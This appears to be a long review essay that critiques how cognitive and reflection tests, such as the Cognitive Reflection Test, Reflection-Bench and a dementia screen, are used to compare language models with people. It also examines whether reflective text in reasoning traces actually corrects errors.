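The models made mistakes even with the history in view. On the image versions of the box test, their scores ranged from 0 to 1. Automatic notes restating the current position didn't significantly help on the box conditions the team tested. The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the task, whereas models struggle to use it even when it is visible.

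The first half of this conclusion is convincing, but the second probably mixes reasoning with vision. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the team added a text description to the image, although the text contained no new information about the boxes. GPT-5 could evidently plan its moves once it had the positions in words. The best models matched or exceeded the human scores on the text versions of all three tests.

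The team also checked whether people and models found the same conditions difficult. Across the ten conditions in the table, the typical correlation between two participants' scores was .79. Only GPT-5 (.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (.79) matched people about as closely. The other eight models had correlations near zero or negative, so some did relatively well where people did badly.

This agreement is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it seems. People scored higher on each of the six box conditions than on any of the four card conditions, partly because a perfect player makes no avoidable errors with the boxes but usually loses points on the cards while discovering each new rule. If a model's scores showed the same gap between the tests but were in random order within each test, they would have an average correlation of about .73 with the human scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may therefore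 have matched the human pattern largely because they did well on the box test.

### When the leader depends on the format

Measurement invariance makes a prediction that the matrix puzzles can test. If the intercepts and loadings are equal, then, apart from error:

model's score − person's score = loading × (model's ability − person's ability)

Tests load positively on the ability they measure, so whoever has more of that ability should score higher on every test of it. But the lead changed between two versions of the puzzles. On the image version, people averaged 81% in an earlier study, and none of the ten models exceeded 49%. On the multiple-choice text version, nine people averaged 43%, and Grok 4 Fast scored 69%.

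The two versions therefore can't both measure the same ability in the same way in people and in this model. Haznitrama and colleagues defend the text version by arguing that reasoning ability is independent of format by definition, but a definition can't guarantee that a particular puzzle measures the ability. Besides reasoning, the image puzzles require good vision, and the text puzzles require paying attention to letters and digits, which many people find tedious.

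The small human sample doesn't explain the reversal. With nine people, the true average on the text puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 56%, still below 69%. But different people did the image puzzles, and the puzzles themselves differed. The 2026 tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues matched the formats more closely, using the same algebra problems about balanced scales in words and in pictures. Successive models approached mastery of the written version much sooner than the picture version.

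### Other differences between the two test-takers

New items protect against contamination, but they have no norms. The publishers of the Wechsler tests guard their questions but replace them only every ten to twenty years, as Ohlsson and colleagues explain, so models may have seen some of them. A researcher can generate new puzzles by computer in an afternoon, but then has to find people to take them. The need to recruit people is one reason the human samples for NeuroCognition were so small. The 11 people who took the box and card tests were also aged 18 to 29 and fairly familiar with cognitive tasks, so they are a useful comparison group but too narrow a sample to provide a norm for adults.

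The number of runs matters because norms usually come from people who each took the test once. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs. A researcher who ran it once could have reported almost any level of ability. Reporting the best of several runs would have given the model an advantage that the people in the norms didn't have. Setting the temperature to zero may not remove the variation between runs. Didenko's team cites an experiment in which a large model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs at that setting.

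People and models also have different tools during a test. People do the Wechsler arithmetic problems without pen and paper, but a model's reasoning trace serves as written working, and a model that can run code also has a calculator. Google DeepMind's protocol would give people and models the same tools, but the conditions may still be unequal because a model can read a long page of notes much faster than a person can.

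Norms also depend on test-takers understanding the task and trying their best. In the 2024 Wechsler study, the researchers left the word "Listen" in some instructions, and some models answered "Okay, I'm listening!" and went no further. This failure reflects the instructions more than the models' memory. *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools*, an Italian study that used tests for damage to the front of the brain, kept the original procedures to make the comparison between people and models fair. It acknowledges, however, that better prompts might have removed some of the apparent impairments.

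More reasoning doesn't always raise a model's score. Haznitrama's team found that four models scored higher on the multiple-choice text puzzles with reasoning turned off, perhaps because long reasoning made them more likely to be misled by wrong options. A fair comparison might therefore include one result with the instructions people receive and another with the settings under which the model performs best.

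### A dementia test for chatbots

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment is a short test that doctors use to check for early signs of dementia. They generally consider a score of 26 or more out of 30 normal. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave the test to five chatbots in *Age against the machine*, a paper in the *BMJ*'s Christmas issue, which is known for light-hearted research. Scimex's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia* reports that GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16.

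Dayan and his co-authors concluded that nearly all the chatbots showed mild cognitive impairment. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *Age against the machine*, they added that "older" chatbots tended to do worse, as older patients do.

The cut-off of 26 works for people because most healthy adults can do the tasks, so a low score suggests something may have gone wrong, but there is no equivalent group of healthy chatbots to compare a chatbot's score with. The chatbots did worst on visual tasks, which they took through text prompts. The test also asks for today's date and the name of the city, which a chatbot can't know unless its software supplies them. GPT-4o was classed as "normal" and GPT-4 as "impaired" because of a one-point difference, which a second run might have reversed.

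The comparison with ageing is worse, because a decline means that the same individual once did better, and Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 are different models. A model's parameters don't deteriorate after its release, so Gemini 1.0 probably would have scored just as badly on its first day. The chatbots' results show that newer models were more capable, which was already clear from other tests.

The cut-off can also fail across groups of people. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* examined cognitively healthy people from ethnic minorities in the UK. Only 52.5% scored in the normal range on the Montreal test, compared with 96.5% and 98% on two other screening tests. Pass rates were lower among participants with less education or weaker English. These participants seem to have had a lower intercept in the equation, and a doctor relying on the usual cut-off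 would have suspected impairment in nearly half of the people examined.

### Two kinds of comparison

Researchers can claim that a model did better than most people on certain items, under stated conditions, even without measurement invariance. They need a suitable sample of people, enough runs of the model, and an honest description of what the people and the model could each see and use. For example, Grok 4 Fast did better than nine people on the text puzzles, whatever ability the puzzles measure.

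The claim that the model reasons better than those people does require invariance. Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding even for comparisons between countries. Didenko and colleagues cite one of them, the political scientist Christian Welzel, along with critics who reply that ignoring the problem distorts the conclusions. A looser standard is easier to defend for comparisons between countries, because people everywhere have similar memory limits and usually take surveys in similar ways. When people are compared with models, the test format can determine who scores higher, as the reversal on the matrix puzzles shows.

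Rankings of models may be more reliable than comparisons with a human average. Didenko's team gave 20 models 224 scenarios about cultural values, each with two defensible choices. Changing the topic, the language or the model's role could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed broadly similar. A shift of that size could easily move a model from one side of a human average to the other. The scenarios measured values, so researchers would need to test whether rankings of abilities are as stable.

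A score at the 99.5th percentile for working memory is thus good evidence that a model can reorder a list of numbers in its prompt. Nothing in the test required the model to remember information that had left the prompt, so the score is poor evidence that it can remember last week's instructions once they are gone from the prompt.

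## What tests of reflection require a model to do

Researchers have given language models the Cognitive Reflection Test and Reflection-Bench, a set of psychological tasks adapted for models. One way to judge either test is to work out the simplest strategy that would pass it. If a program of a few lines could pass without reflecting, a pass alone isn't evidence of reflection, although a particular model may have used a more sophisticated strategy.

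### The bat and the ball

In the best-known item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2x = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

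*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure how able or inclined people are to hold back the first answer that comes to mind. In one of its three items, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people must work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The intuitive answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5 minutes. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people must work out when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, rather than the intuitive day 24. Among 3,428 people, most of them students, the average score was 1.24 out of 3, and a third got all three items wrong.

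Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answers tempt people. Test-takers often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents next to it, but never the other way around. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did much better on a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. That problem needs the same equation but has no obvious wrong answer.

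### Reflection or arithmetic

Psychologists have argued for years about whether the Cognitive Reflection Test measures reflection, skill with numbers or intelligence. Frederick found that scores correlated at .44 with the SAT and .43 with a short test of general mental ability, but only .22 with a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking.

In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) separated the ability to reject the tempting answer from the ability to calculate the right one. In their first study, calculation helped predict how well people did on other decision tasks, and reflection added nothing to the prediction. They also pointed out that rejecting the tempting answer takes some arithmetic, because a person has to see that $1.00 + $0.10 + $0.10 is not $1.10.

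Frederick later designed a study with two of the critics. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people an eight-item version of the test and eight ordinary mathematics problems of similar difficulty. The mathematics problems predicted numeracy better, but the reflection test was the better predictor of everything else they measured, including patience, attitudes to risk, belief in the paranormal, and success on trick questions that need little or no mathematics.

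Participants then learned which of their answers were wrong and tried again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. The new scores predicted numeracy better than the first scores had, but they predicted patience, risk-taking and success on the trick questions less well. These results would be expected if the original test measures whether people notice their own mistakes, because participants no longer had to do that on the second attempt.

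That result is good evidence that reflection is part of the score, but probably not the larger part. Participants corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes even after learning which answers were wrong. After adjustment for measurement error, the test correlated at .88 with both the mathematics problems and the trick questions.

Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, add that several mental processes can lead to the same answer. Time spent on an item should indicate reflection, but it correlates only weakly with answering correctly (.18). They also gave 249 people 250 problems that involved weighing uncertain clues but contained no traps. People with high reflection scores made better choices, but the same model of decision-making best fitted both high and low scorers. High scorers seemed to use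 the same process more consistently.

### Models that were never tempted

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tested OpenAI models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, all now old. They used 150 new items, 50 modelled on each of Frederick's originals, because the originals were probably in the models' training data. They also gave a sample of the new items to 455 people. The table shows the results for people and three of the models.

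| Test-taker | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest and earliest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. The larger GPT-3 models processed the questions well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answer, and they gave it more often than people did. The ChatGPT models largely avoided it.

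Unlike the earlier models, the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, which may have served as reflection. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this by asking for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly. Written reasoning made more difference for GPT-3-davinci-003. Telling it to use algebra raised its correct answers from 5% to 28% and reduced its tempting wrong answers from 80% to 29%.

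Frederick's definition of reflection requires a person or model to hold back a first response. When ChatGPT-4 had to answer at once, it gave the tempting wrong answer to only 10% of the items. Its immediate answer to most of the others was correct, so there was no error for written reasoning to fix. Hagendorff and colleagues describe this as well-developed intuition, which seems fair, so a score of 96% mostly doesn't measure reflection.

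The items can also be solved with shortcuts. The bat-and-ball answer is the total minus the difference, divided by two. The machine answer is the time given in the question, and the lily-pad answer is one day less than the time given. GPT-3-davinci-003 picked up these patterns from solved examples in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the machine items after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the lily-pad items after seven, and from zero to about 78% on the bat-and-ball items after 30. Two smaller models got 15% of all the items right. Nearly all of their correct answers were on machine items, apparently because they repeated whichever number appeared most often.

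Researchers could test whether a wrong answer tempts a model by measuring the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compared the probabilities of the right and tempting answers to items of this kind. It did so to find abilities that small models' written answers miss, but the same comparison could help here. If a model gives "10 cents" a probability of 70% and "5 cents" 20% before any reasoning, then answers "5 cents" after a reasoning trace, it has overridden its first answer. It has not done so if "5 cents" had a probability of 95% from the start.

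*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* used its own new versions of the test and found that the hardest questions for people were not always the hardest for models. By 2025, the ordinary version could no longer usefully distinguish between capable models. In *Rationality Check!* (2025), all the advanced models did better than people on it.

### Familiar puzzles with the trick removed

A model that has learned the usual answer to a famous puzzle may give the same answer to a question that only looks like the puzzle. Researchers can use this to write test questions with a wrong answer that models are likely to give.

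In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) first changed only the numbers in 50 lily-pad problems. In one changed problem, infections in a city triple every day and reach everyone on day 6, and the model must work out when they had reached 1/27 of the population. The answer is day 3, three triplings earlier, so subtracting one day no longer works. The average accuracy of five models fell from 86.8% on the original problems to 68.5% with two numbers changed and 53.1% with three changed. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did well on the problems with new numbers.

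They then kept most of the problem's wording but changed its principle, so that infections rose by the same number each day instead of doubling. The five models' accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.5%. Across changed versions of all three kinds of item, o1-preview got 10% right, and 82.5% of its mistakes came from treating the new problem as the old one.

The comparison with people in this study is much weaker. Ma and colleagues tested five researchers from their own laboratory, each on a fifth of the problems. The researchers did better on the steady-growth version than on the original, but this is not evidence of reflection, because a person who carelessly halves the number of days gets the right answer when growth is steady. Some of the models' scores are also suspiciously low, such as the 1.5% average on altered bat-and-ball items about distances along a partly shared route. Unclear wording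 might explain these scores, and a test of five colleagues is not enough to rule that out.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used newer models, more people and no mathematics beyond simple counting. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

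Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the riddle as if it had a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually switched to a literal answer when the riddle required one.

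Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people reason flexibly from the content of a question, while models respond to its appearance. Their data partly support this. People looked for a trick in 63% of the real riddles and 12% of the altered ones, a difference of 51 percentage points, compared with 33 points for the models. But people had an easier task. Each person saw three riddles of each kind in mixed order and could learn that some had no trick, whereas the models saw every riddle in a new conversation. People also had no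 time limit, while none of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked them for an answer with a one-sentence explanation.

Puzzles with the trick removed therefore test reflection in models better than the originals do, because a model has to override the usual answer, which is a real source of error. But Fascendini's team gave the models almost no room to do so, and the reasoning model in the study by Ma and colleagues dates from 2024. Neither study shows how often today's strongest models give the usual answer to altered puzzles when they can reason first.

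### Reflection-Bench

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reflection much more broadly than resisting a first answer. It adopts a definition from medical education, "attentive, critical, exploratory and iterative interactions with one's thoughts and actions", with the intention of changing them. It turns this into a cycle in which someone predicts what will happen, makes a decision, notices a surprise, recalls what they did, imagines what another choice would have brought, and updates their beliefs. The last step, meta-reflection, is to find a pattern across many such cycles.

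Each of these seven abilities has its own task, adapted from an established psychological test. The table gives the simplest strategy that would do well on each task. Its last column uses the senses of reflection distinguished earlier: overriding a first answer, revising beliefs about the environment, and monitoring one's own thinking.

| Task and intended ability | What the model does | Simplest successful strategy | Sense of reflection a good score could support |
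|---|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction (prediction) | Forecasts tomorrow's weather from today's weather and a sensor reading | Count what followed each of the four combinations | Revising beliefs |
| Card sorting (decision-making) | Matches cards by a hidden rule that changes every 12 trials | Keep a rule until an error, then try the next one | Revising beliefs |
| Oddball (perception) | Comments on eight sentences, one of them off topic | Always say that one sentence doesn't belong | None |
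| 2-back (memory) | Judges whether each letter matches the one two places earlier | Look two letters back in the prompt | None |
| Double-choice gambling (counterfactual thinking) | Picks one of four decks, sees the result and may pick again | Keep a gain, change decks after a loss | Revising beliefs, but only weakly |
| Reversal learning (belief updating) | Chooses between two options whose chances of reward swap halfway through | Repeat a choice that paid, change after one that didn't | Revising beliefs |
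| Meta-bandit (meta-reflection) | Chooses between two options whose rewards swap every two trials | Count the trials in pairs | Revising beliefs about a pattern over time |

Li and colleagues tested 16 models, including o1-preview, DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-4o. They prompted the models to give a choice with no explanation or to answer freely, and they also prompted all but the reasoning models to reason step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had the highest average, 68.78 out of 100, followed by o1-preview with 66.57. With their best prompts, seven models scored above 60, eight scored between 50 and 60, and the smallest scored below 50.

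These averages leave out the meta-bandit task, which every model failed. Counting it as a zero would lower the top score to about 59. Random play also scores well above zero. Li and colleagues simulated a million random players on five of the tasks, and their average was about 41. No model beat 95% of the random players on all five tasks. In reversal learning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57.63 with the prompt that gave it the top average, compared with an average of 56.47 for the random players.

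### Passing without reflecting

A program could do the card-sorting task with only a list of the three possible rules and an instruction to move to the next one after each error. The task has six blocks of 12 trials, with one rule per block, and the program would make at most two errors in each block before finding the right rule. It would therefore get at least 60 of the 72 trials right, or 83%. The best models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 81%.

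The models had difficulty abandoning the first rule. Their average accuracy was 80% while the rule was shape, 44% after it changed to colour, 26% after it changed to number, and 76% after it changed back to shape. The fall to 26% may be partly due to an error in the researchers' instructions. The published version lists two cards with the number 1 and none with a 3, so if the models received that version, some cards had no match under the number rule.

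In the oddball task, the model reads, for instance, seven sentences about the Great Wall of China and one about the potassium in bananas, and is instructed only to write short comments. A program compares each sentence of the response with a fixed sentence expressing strong surprise and bases the score on the closest match. Every set contains an odd sentence, so a model that expressed surprise at every set would not lose points. A model may also detect the odd sentence but not mention it, because it was not told to look for mistakes. This may be why o1-preview scored 27 at best, while Llama 3.3, a less capable model, reached 60.

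A perfect score on the 2-back task requires only looking up the letter two places earlier in the prompt and comparing it with the current one. Three models got everything right. Most letters don't match, so answering "no" every time gives a score of 58%, and several models scored close to that or below it. On a harder version, in which the matching letter is four places back, five of the 16 models had the same score of about 59.6%, so they may have been repeating one answer.

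The gambling task gives the player a second choice after showing the result of the first. One deck pays $100 each time but has a 10% chance of a $1,250 loss, so it loses $25 per turn on average. The best deck gains $30 on average. If keeping a choice means keeping the result already shown, a player can pick the first of these decks every time and switch to the best deck only after a loss. The average gain is then

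0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $30 = $93

A person might follow this rule after imagining what the other decks would have paid, which is the counterfactual thinking Li and colleagues wanted to measure. But a program could follow it just as successfully without imagining anything.

In reversal learning, the scoring actually favours a reflex over good judgement. The better option pays on 80% of trials and the worse one on 20%. Psychologists call the simplest strategy win-stay-lose-switch. It returns to the better option after a win there, which has a probability of 0.8, or after a loss on the worse option, which also has a probability of 0.8. It therefore chooses the better option 80% of the time and earns a reward on 68% of trials:

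0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A player who worked out which option was better and always chose it would earn a reward on 80% of trials. However, Li and colleagues score a model by comparing its last five choices with the true chances of reward. They treat the share of choices that go to an option as the model's belief about how often that option gives a reward. The player who always chooses the better option therefore appears to believe that it gives a reward 100% of the time, an error of 0.20. The average error for win-stay-lose-switch is only about 0.13, so the worse strategy gets the higher score. Weather prediction has a similar flaw, because a forecaster who always names the more likely weather loses points for appearing too certain.

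### Rewards that reverse every two trials

The meta-bandit task is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". It has two options, left and right. One of them always pays and the other never does, and they swap after every second trial. Nobody tells the model about the swaps. These are the first eight of 40 trials:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
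| Option that pays | Left | Left | Right | Right | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Win-stay-lose-switch chooses | Left | Left | Left | Right | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Its result | Win | Win | Loss | Win | Loss | Win | Loss | Win |
| A counting program chooses | Left | Left | Right | Right | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Its result | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win |

After the first two trials, win-stay-lose-switch loses at every swap and wins on the next trial, so it wins about 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. A program that counts to two and then switches sides wins every trial once its switches match the swaps. If its first guess is wrong, it switches sides for the second trial and matches the swaps from then on, so it loses only one of 40 trials.

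Most models used win-stay-lose-switch, and none found the pattern. Li and colleagues see this as a critical limitation for AI systems that have to act on their own. The failure is striking because the prompt included all of the model's choices and results, which together showed which option was rewarded on each trial. The reasoning models o1-preview and R1 failed too, so the lack of a reasoning trace can't fully explain the failure.

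However, Li and colleagues did not give the meta-bandit task to people, and win-stay-lose-switch is often a sensible strategy. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a task in which a missing reward signaled that the options had swapped, so win-stay-lose-switch was the best strategy. People's choices followed it at 98% of the swaps. Some people would probably carry the habit over to the meta-bandit task, at least for a while.

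A player can find the pattern without "meta-reflection". They could ignore their own strategy, see that the rewarded options go left, left, right, right, and continue the series, which would only involve revising a belief about the environment. The best argument for using the term is that a player might instead notice their own strategy failing on every other trial and abandon it for that reason, which would be a judgement about their own thinking. Both players would make the same choices and get the same score.

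The failure is equally hard to interpret, because a model could accurately track how likely each of its choices was to be wrong without discovering why. In most of the seven tasks, the researcher also tells the model after each choice whether the choice was right or how much it earned. A model that receives this feedback doesn't need to detect its own errors, so these tasks can't show whether it can.

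### The case for Reflection-Bench

Besides self-monitoring, Li and colleagues wanted to test whether a model can form beliefs about a changing environment and revise them when they turn out to be wrong. Card sorting, reversal learning and the meta-bandit task require some version of this, and a model that still sorts by shape long after the rule has changed has plainly failed to do it. The simplest-strategy check is also limited, because each of the small programs above needs a programmer who already knows the task, while a model has to find a suitable strategy for all seven tasks by itself. Doing so would be good evidence of flexibility, but a model could learn flexibly without examining its own reasoning.

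They also argue that a model can't pass by recalling answers from its training data, because researchers can change the chances of reward, the number of trials between swaps and the order of the cards. This is an advantage over the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose three items are famous. But a model can still learn strategies. Its training data may include many descriptions of win-stay-lose-switch, which would help it on several of the tasks whatever the settings.

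Li and colleagues checked for contamination by testing Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur did no better than the original Llama, which they took as evidence that familiarity with such tests gives no advantage. But Centaur may be bad at playing these games. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), it played a simple reversal task 32 times. On average it shifted only slightly away from the option that had stopped giving rewards, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. Training a model to predict people's choices doesn't necessarily teach it to choose well, so Centaur's result is weak evidence of what other models have learned from their training data.

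### Later models

The 16 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and in March 2026 Li and colleagues' project page showed no results for newer models. Studies of similar tasks suggest the scores are out of date. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models except DeepSeek's found the first card-sorting rule in fewer rounds than people. Most of their errors still came from sticking with an old rule, whereas people made more random errors. In the NeuroCognition battery, the best models at least matched people on the text version of card sorting.

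Reasoning before answering seems to help models a great deal. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) had models press buttons to find the one with different odds. With extended reasoning, all eight configurations tested made good use of additional evidence, and their success rate improved by 40 percentage points on average. Only one configuration made good use of the evidence without any reasoning.

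There is also evidence that models can do more than win-stay-lose-switch. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested people and models on a task in which the correct responses to several stimuli all reversed at once. In some sessions, a model reversed all its responses after a single error, as if it had understood that the correct responses had changed together. In other sessions, it relearned them gradually. People showed both patterns too.

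GPT-6 Astra can work out the unstated rules of unfamiliar environments on ARC-AGI-3, so a current model could very likely discover that two options swap every two trials. A harder version could change the interval without warning, from two trials to three and later to five. A program that only counts to two would then fail, and a model would have to notice that a previously perfect rule had stopped working. But it could infer this from the missing rewards. To test self-monitoring, researchers would have to withhold the rewards and ask the model which of its choices were probably wrong.

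## Whether reflective text corrects errors

A model gets no feedback partway through a mathematics problem, so any correction it makes at that point has to come from the model itself. Researchers often infer such corrections from the wording of the reasoning trace. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) presents a training method meant to teach models from their own mistakes. On a set of competition problems, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for a baseline model, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. *Reflective Recovery* treats these higher counts as a sign that the model can monitor its reasoning and recover from errors. But a model could write "I was wrong" more often because it catches more of its mistakes, because it makes more of them, or because its training text contained the phrase more often. To find out whether the model corrected an error, researchers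 have to compare its answer before the phrase with its answer after it.

A model can also admit an error without correcting it. zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes a game in which the player either gathers resources or spends several days building a farm that produces them. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote "This was a critical mistake", added that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. A single game can't show how often this happens.

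### Answers before and after a check

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what happens when a model keeps reasoning after reaching an answer. They gave eight reasoning models problems from five mathematics sets and collected 3,427 traces from each model. A separate language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

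Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection mostly confirms a model's first answer. More than 90% of the reflections they studied kept the answer, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up between a sixth and almost half of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures don't show how good the models are at correcting errors, because a right answer needs no correction. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, gets 200 first answers wrong and repairs 20 of them without spoiling any right ones. It has repaired an answer on only 2% of the problems, but it has repaired 10% of its errors. If it checked each answer once and repaired all 200 errors, 80% of its checks would still have confirmed the answer. The more useful figure is the conditional correction rate:

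conditional correction rate = wrong first answers repaired / all wrong first answers

Counting reflections instead of problems also understates how often a model corrects its errors. On the easiest of the five sets, Qwen3-8B gave about seven answers per trace. If the first of seven answers is wrong and the other six are right, only one of the six reflections counts as a correction, even though the model fixed its only error.

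Kang and colleagues also published the accuracy of first and final answers, which is enough to calculate a net rate:

net correction rate = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100% − first accuracy)

The rate is net because each right answer that the model spoils cancels out one repair.

| Model | First answers right | Final answers right | Net correction rate | Net rate on MATH-500 (easiest set) | Net rate on AIME 2025 (hard competition problems) |
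|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 3% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 10% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
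| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | 2% |

On average across the five sets, the models corrected 7 to 19% of their errors, which is more than "fewer than 2%" suggests but still a small share. They seem to have done much better on easy problems, perhaps because many errors there are slips, while a model that lacks the key idea for a hard problem will fail however often it checks.

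Some of the apparent corrections may be marking errors, however. When people reviewed 426 of the marked answers, they judged about 6% to be wrongly marked. If the marking program mistakes an intermediate result for a first answer, the trace will appear to contain an error that was later corrected. On the 500 problems of the easiest set, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had 24 wrong first answers and eight wrong final answers. If 6% of those 500 traces were wrongly marked, the 30 marking errors could account for all 16 apparent corrections.

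Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even fewer corrections. They sorted 277,534 reasoning steps into 17 kinds, such as checking earlier work and diagnosing a failed attempt. In an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1, checks after the first answer corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. In QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, these checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Chen and colleagues report that the newer MiniMax-M2 monitored itself more effectively.

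The models also didn't seem to check more when they were more likely to be wrong. Qwen3-8B gave 6.9 answers per trace on the easiest set and 3.7 on AIME 2025, though checks prompted by doubt should have been more common on hard problems. It may have done more of its checking on the hard problems before it reached an answer.

### Checks before the first answer

A model might write 17 × 24 = 406 in the middle of a longer problem, then correct it to 408 before using it. Kang and colleagues' method would record only that the model's first answer to the problem was right. So their results can't rule out that reflection corrects many errors early in a trace.

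*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) included checks of intermediate results, found that 85 to 95% of them merely confirmed earlier work, and concluded that models check too much. But if one intermediate result in ten were wrong, a perfect checker would confirm the other nine, so the finding is compatible with both excellent and useless checking. It does show that most checks add to the token cost without changing the answer.

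*Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" in a trace by whether it comes before or after the point where the probability that the model gives to the answer jumps. It calls a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall". A "recall" typically introduces a second look at an answer that the model has largely settled on. Counting both kinds together will therefore underestimate how often "wait" leads to a correction when there is still something to correct.

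Studies of reflective text usually rely on a language model to decide what counts as a revision, and the choice of model can reverse the result. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some written before reinforcement learning and some after. By the experts' labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's roughly matched the experts'. Sixty sentences are too few to measure the rise precisely, but enough to show that researchers should check an automated judge against human labels before trusting a trend.

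### Training on reflection

Models trained on long reflective traces do better, which is odd if reflection rarely changes an answer. To investigate, Kang and colleagues cut traces from Qwen3-8B after the first through sixth appearance of an answer. They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each of the six resulting datasets. All six had the same number of tokens, so the datasets with more reflection covered fewer problems.

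Models trained on traces with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers contributed 3.75 of those points, and later corrections only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that long traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem. The split was more even with traces from DeepSeek-R1, where first answers contributed 2.65 points and later corrections 1.15.

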